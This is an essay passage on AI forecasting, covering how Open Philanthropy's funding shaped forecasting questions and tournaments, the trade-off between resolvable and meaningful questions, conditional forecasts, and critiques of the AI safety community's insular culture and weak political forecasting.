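The best documents on funders' influence are two contracts with Hypermind, a forecasting company. In the first, worth $121,124, Open Philanthropy paid Hypermind to work with Metaculus on an AI tournament, and classed the work under risks from advanced AI. The contract listed four themes: hardware, benchmarks, research trends, and economic and financial impact. The tournament's 111 questions fell into almost the same groups, according to an analysis by Open Philanthropy (2023). This suggests that Open Philanthropy had a say in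 the questions, though it may only have described what Metaculus proposed. The second contract, in March 2021, was for $147,180 (Open Philanthropy, *Hypermind — AI Forecasting*).

Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament in 2019, before Metaculus posted either of its AGI questions. The large grants came too late to explain those questions, but the funder was already interested in AI by then, which could help explain them.

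Funding can also affect who makes the forecasts more than which questions they answer. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt used Open Philanthropy's money to pay Hypermind's forecasters to predict AI test scores. He guessed that without that money, the main difference would have been that he hired Good Judgment's forecasters instead.

If funders had mainly wanted help with their own decisions, there should be many public questions about those decisions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) gives examples, such as whether a particular safety research agenda will succeed, or how Open Philanthropy will later judge its own AI grants. Sempere found that AI forecasters had rarely tied questions to decisions like these, and admitted that such questions might be worse as forecasting questions. Open Philanthropy's staff did forecast the results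 of their grants, but in-house.

Worry therefore best explains what AI forecasters asked about, and the need for questions that could be settled explains the form those questions took. Funders strengthened both tendencies, and their influence may now be growing. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered $8 million to $10 million for AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning. Its *Request for Proposals* closed in early February 2026, and by the end of that month it had decided to wind down its Forecasting Fund and support fewer of the projects than planned.

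The fund stopped on 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, naming only Navigating Transformative AI as an example. Groups that want to forecast AI therefore still have an obvious place to apply, unlike those that want to forecast floods or elections.

### Questions that can be settled and questions that matter

In an exchange under *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader complained about vague milestones and asked what it means for half of all people to be "permanently unemployable" rather than unemployed. The reader wanted milestones that people could measure without argument. The reply was that no precise definition would help work out how long people have left to influence AI. Both were right, because people may still be arguing about a vague milestone after it is too late to act, but a measurable one might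 pass without affecting anyone's plans.

By June 2023, 69 questions in Open Philanthropy's tournament had resolved. The forecasts showed no overall bias, but the errors varied by measure. Forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of papers. Some of these measures had little to do with AI. The computing questions included a list of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest lacked the graphics chips that AI developers use. Six-month counts of papers may depend on the timing of conference deadlines.

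Forecasters who predict test scores at least find out quickly when they are wrong. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt recalls warning that Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU, 72.5%, was too low, because combining two existing systems would already give 74.2%. By 2025, forecasters could be quite accurate on some tests. Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI analysed expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best score was 40.7%. But on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

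Even quantities that sound exact, such as computing power per dollar, can be ambiguous. In Sempere's example, if a start-up raises $1 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft and then pays them $1 billion for chips and data centres, it is unclear what the computing cost. Questions about automation have a similar problem, because new technology often replaces an activity with a different one. Portable music players, for example, gave people another way to hear music but did not automate concert halls.

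A forecast can also change what it predicts. If forecasters announce that a danger is likely, governments may act and prevent it, and the forecast will look wrong. Forecasters can avoid this by asking how likely the danger would be if nobody acted, but that question can't be settled once somebody acts.

Question writers have tried to avoid these problems by asking several small questions instead of one large one. To find out whether the United States will decline as a world power, Metaculus suggests asking whether it will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies, whether the dollar will stop being the main reserve currency, and whether public debt will pass 200% of national income. Sempere praises a report by CSET, Matheny's former think tank, for combining overlapping questions into an index. An index should be less sensitive to one badly worded definition.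 But sets of questions take more work to write, similar questions are dull to answer, and Sempere doubts that any set can capture an idea like "disempowering humanity".

Others have let experts judge whether the intent of a question has been met. For example, a question about whether an AI will pass a mathematics exam can resolve as yes if a panel is 95% sure that a competent laboratory could build such a system. This would remove the *Montezuma's Revenge* problem, in which a question stays open because nobody bothers to run the test, but it also means that forecasters have to predict the panel's judgment.

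Conditional questions are a more ambitious attempt. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had experts on AI risk draw up branching sets of questions, in which the answer to each changes the probability of what follows. They wanted to find nearer events that would be informative about a distant one. Coefficient Giving also wanted conditional forecasts because they can guide action. In its call for proposals, it noted that a rise in a candidate's chances from 45% to 60% has no clear implications for most people's decisions, whereas an estimate of emissions under a particular carbon tax might have some.

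The answers are easy to misread, however. Suppose governments are considering a pause in AI development. There is a 20% chance of a frightening accident first. Governments will pause with 80% probability if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. In either case, a pause halves the risk of catastrophe:

| | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| After an accident | 10% | 20% |
| With no accident | 2.5% | 5% |
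| Overall | 7.5% | 5.8% |

A forecaster asked "If governments pause, how likely is a catastrophe?" should answer 7.5%, which is higher than the figure for no pause. The pause looks harmful only because governments mostly pause when the situation is already dangerous.

Alexander describes the same flaw in questions about elections and the economy. He hopes AI forecasters can fix it by making a separate forecast for every combination of circumstances, as in the first two rows of the table. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a team of people to forecast. Nobody has yet shown how well this works. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now trying *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation, because researchers can reload a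 saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with a real government.

### A closed culture?

Wording questions better does not help if the same people always choose them. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe forecasting as one of four activities that hold the AI safety community together, alongside safety research, prize competitions, and online forums and career advice. They argue that these activities both build the community and produce its knowledge, and that members who take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations spread its ideas. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a warning about monoculture from the study, notes how much the community relies on trust and reputation, and proposes requiring researchers to publish their evidence so that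 outsiders can challenge it.

At least one forecast has helped lead to new questions for forecasters. Participants in the existential risk tournament predicted that AI would soon master existing tests. Rosenberg, who heads the Forecasting Research Institute, says this partly inspired Open Philanthropy to call for harder tests. Forecasters can now ask how AI will score on those.

The community agrees more on which questions to ask than on the answers. In the 2020 thread, the earliest and latest medians were roughly 70 years apart or more.

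Samotsvety's members also disagreed widely on the chance of an AI takeover, which would be unlikely in a closed culture that enforced its conclusions. But choosing the questions is also a form of influence. Ahmed and colleagues contrast the community with "AI ethics" researchers, who emphasise harms that AI already causes, and few of the questions in the table above address those harms. The study describes how a community sustains its beliefs, which is separate from whether they are accurate.

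Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions avoided some of academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths.

A forecaster who once ranked first on Manifold makes a harsher complaint in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. He estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and argues that it has become a cultural habit, like living in group houses, with few tangible results. Rosenberg replied that forecasts had informed AI companies' safety policies and government research, but that he could not publish most of the details. Another commenter thought that little of Rosenberg's defence would remain without the parts about AI, and that AI forecasting should compete with other AI safety work for funding. Rosenberg broadly agreed.

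The best answer to these critics is that someone had to ask about AI, and few others were doing so. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) surveyed experts over several rounds about which questions and methods deserved priority. They wrote in *Forecasting AI Progress* that people generally considered the topic important, but little work existed and nobody had published an objective overview. They were not complete outsiders, since one of them, David Manheim, later gave feedback on Open Philanthropy's analysis of its tournament. Still, AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so it was a good subject to choose. Sempere lists many faults in forecasting, but he also thinks it does "OK" compared with alternatives such as abstract books about superintelligence and deferring to prominent intellectuals.

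This defends asking about AI. It is a weaker defence of asking so much about test scores and so little about governments.

### Politics

Nardo makes that criticism from inside the community. He says its forecasters had "alpha", an investor's word for an edge over the market, because they took steady trends on logarithmic graphs seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. Those graphs don't help with the questions he now considers important: how Democrats will think about extinction risk from AI, whether the United States and China will negotiate or race, whether job losses will cause a populist backlash and against whom, and whether tension over Taiwan will disrupt the chip supply.

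Nardo also thinks the forecasts are becoming less precise. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* largely alone and looked five years ahead, but he told a single story. A team spent months on *AI 2027*, which covered a shorter period but came with wide probability distributions and two endings. Nardo takes this as a sign that politics is harder to predict than technology. But the first story may look more precise only because Kokotajlo left his doubts out of it.

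The evidence that the community is bad at politics is also thin. It comes mainly from two scenarios with the same lead author, and most of the failed claims were about events several years away. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers forecast politics well on precise questions that usually closed within months. Some of Nardo's questions could be made similarly precise and short-term.

Organisers could ask forecasters whether American and Chinese officials will sign an agreement on AI by a certain date, or whether Taiwan's chip exports will fall by half within a year. Even questions this specific need careful wording. For example, a question about whether a government will nationalise an AI laboratory could resolve as yes if the government rescued a car maker with a self-driving division. A good record on such questions would also be little evidence of an ability to forecast politics ten years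 ahead.
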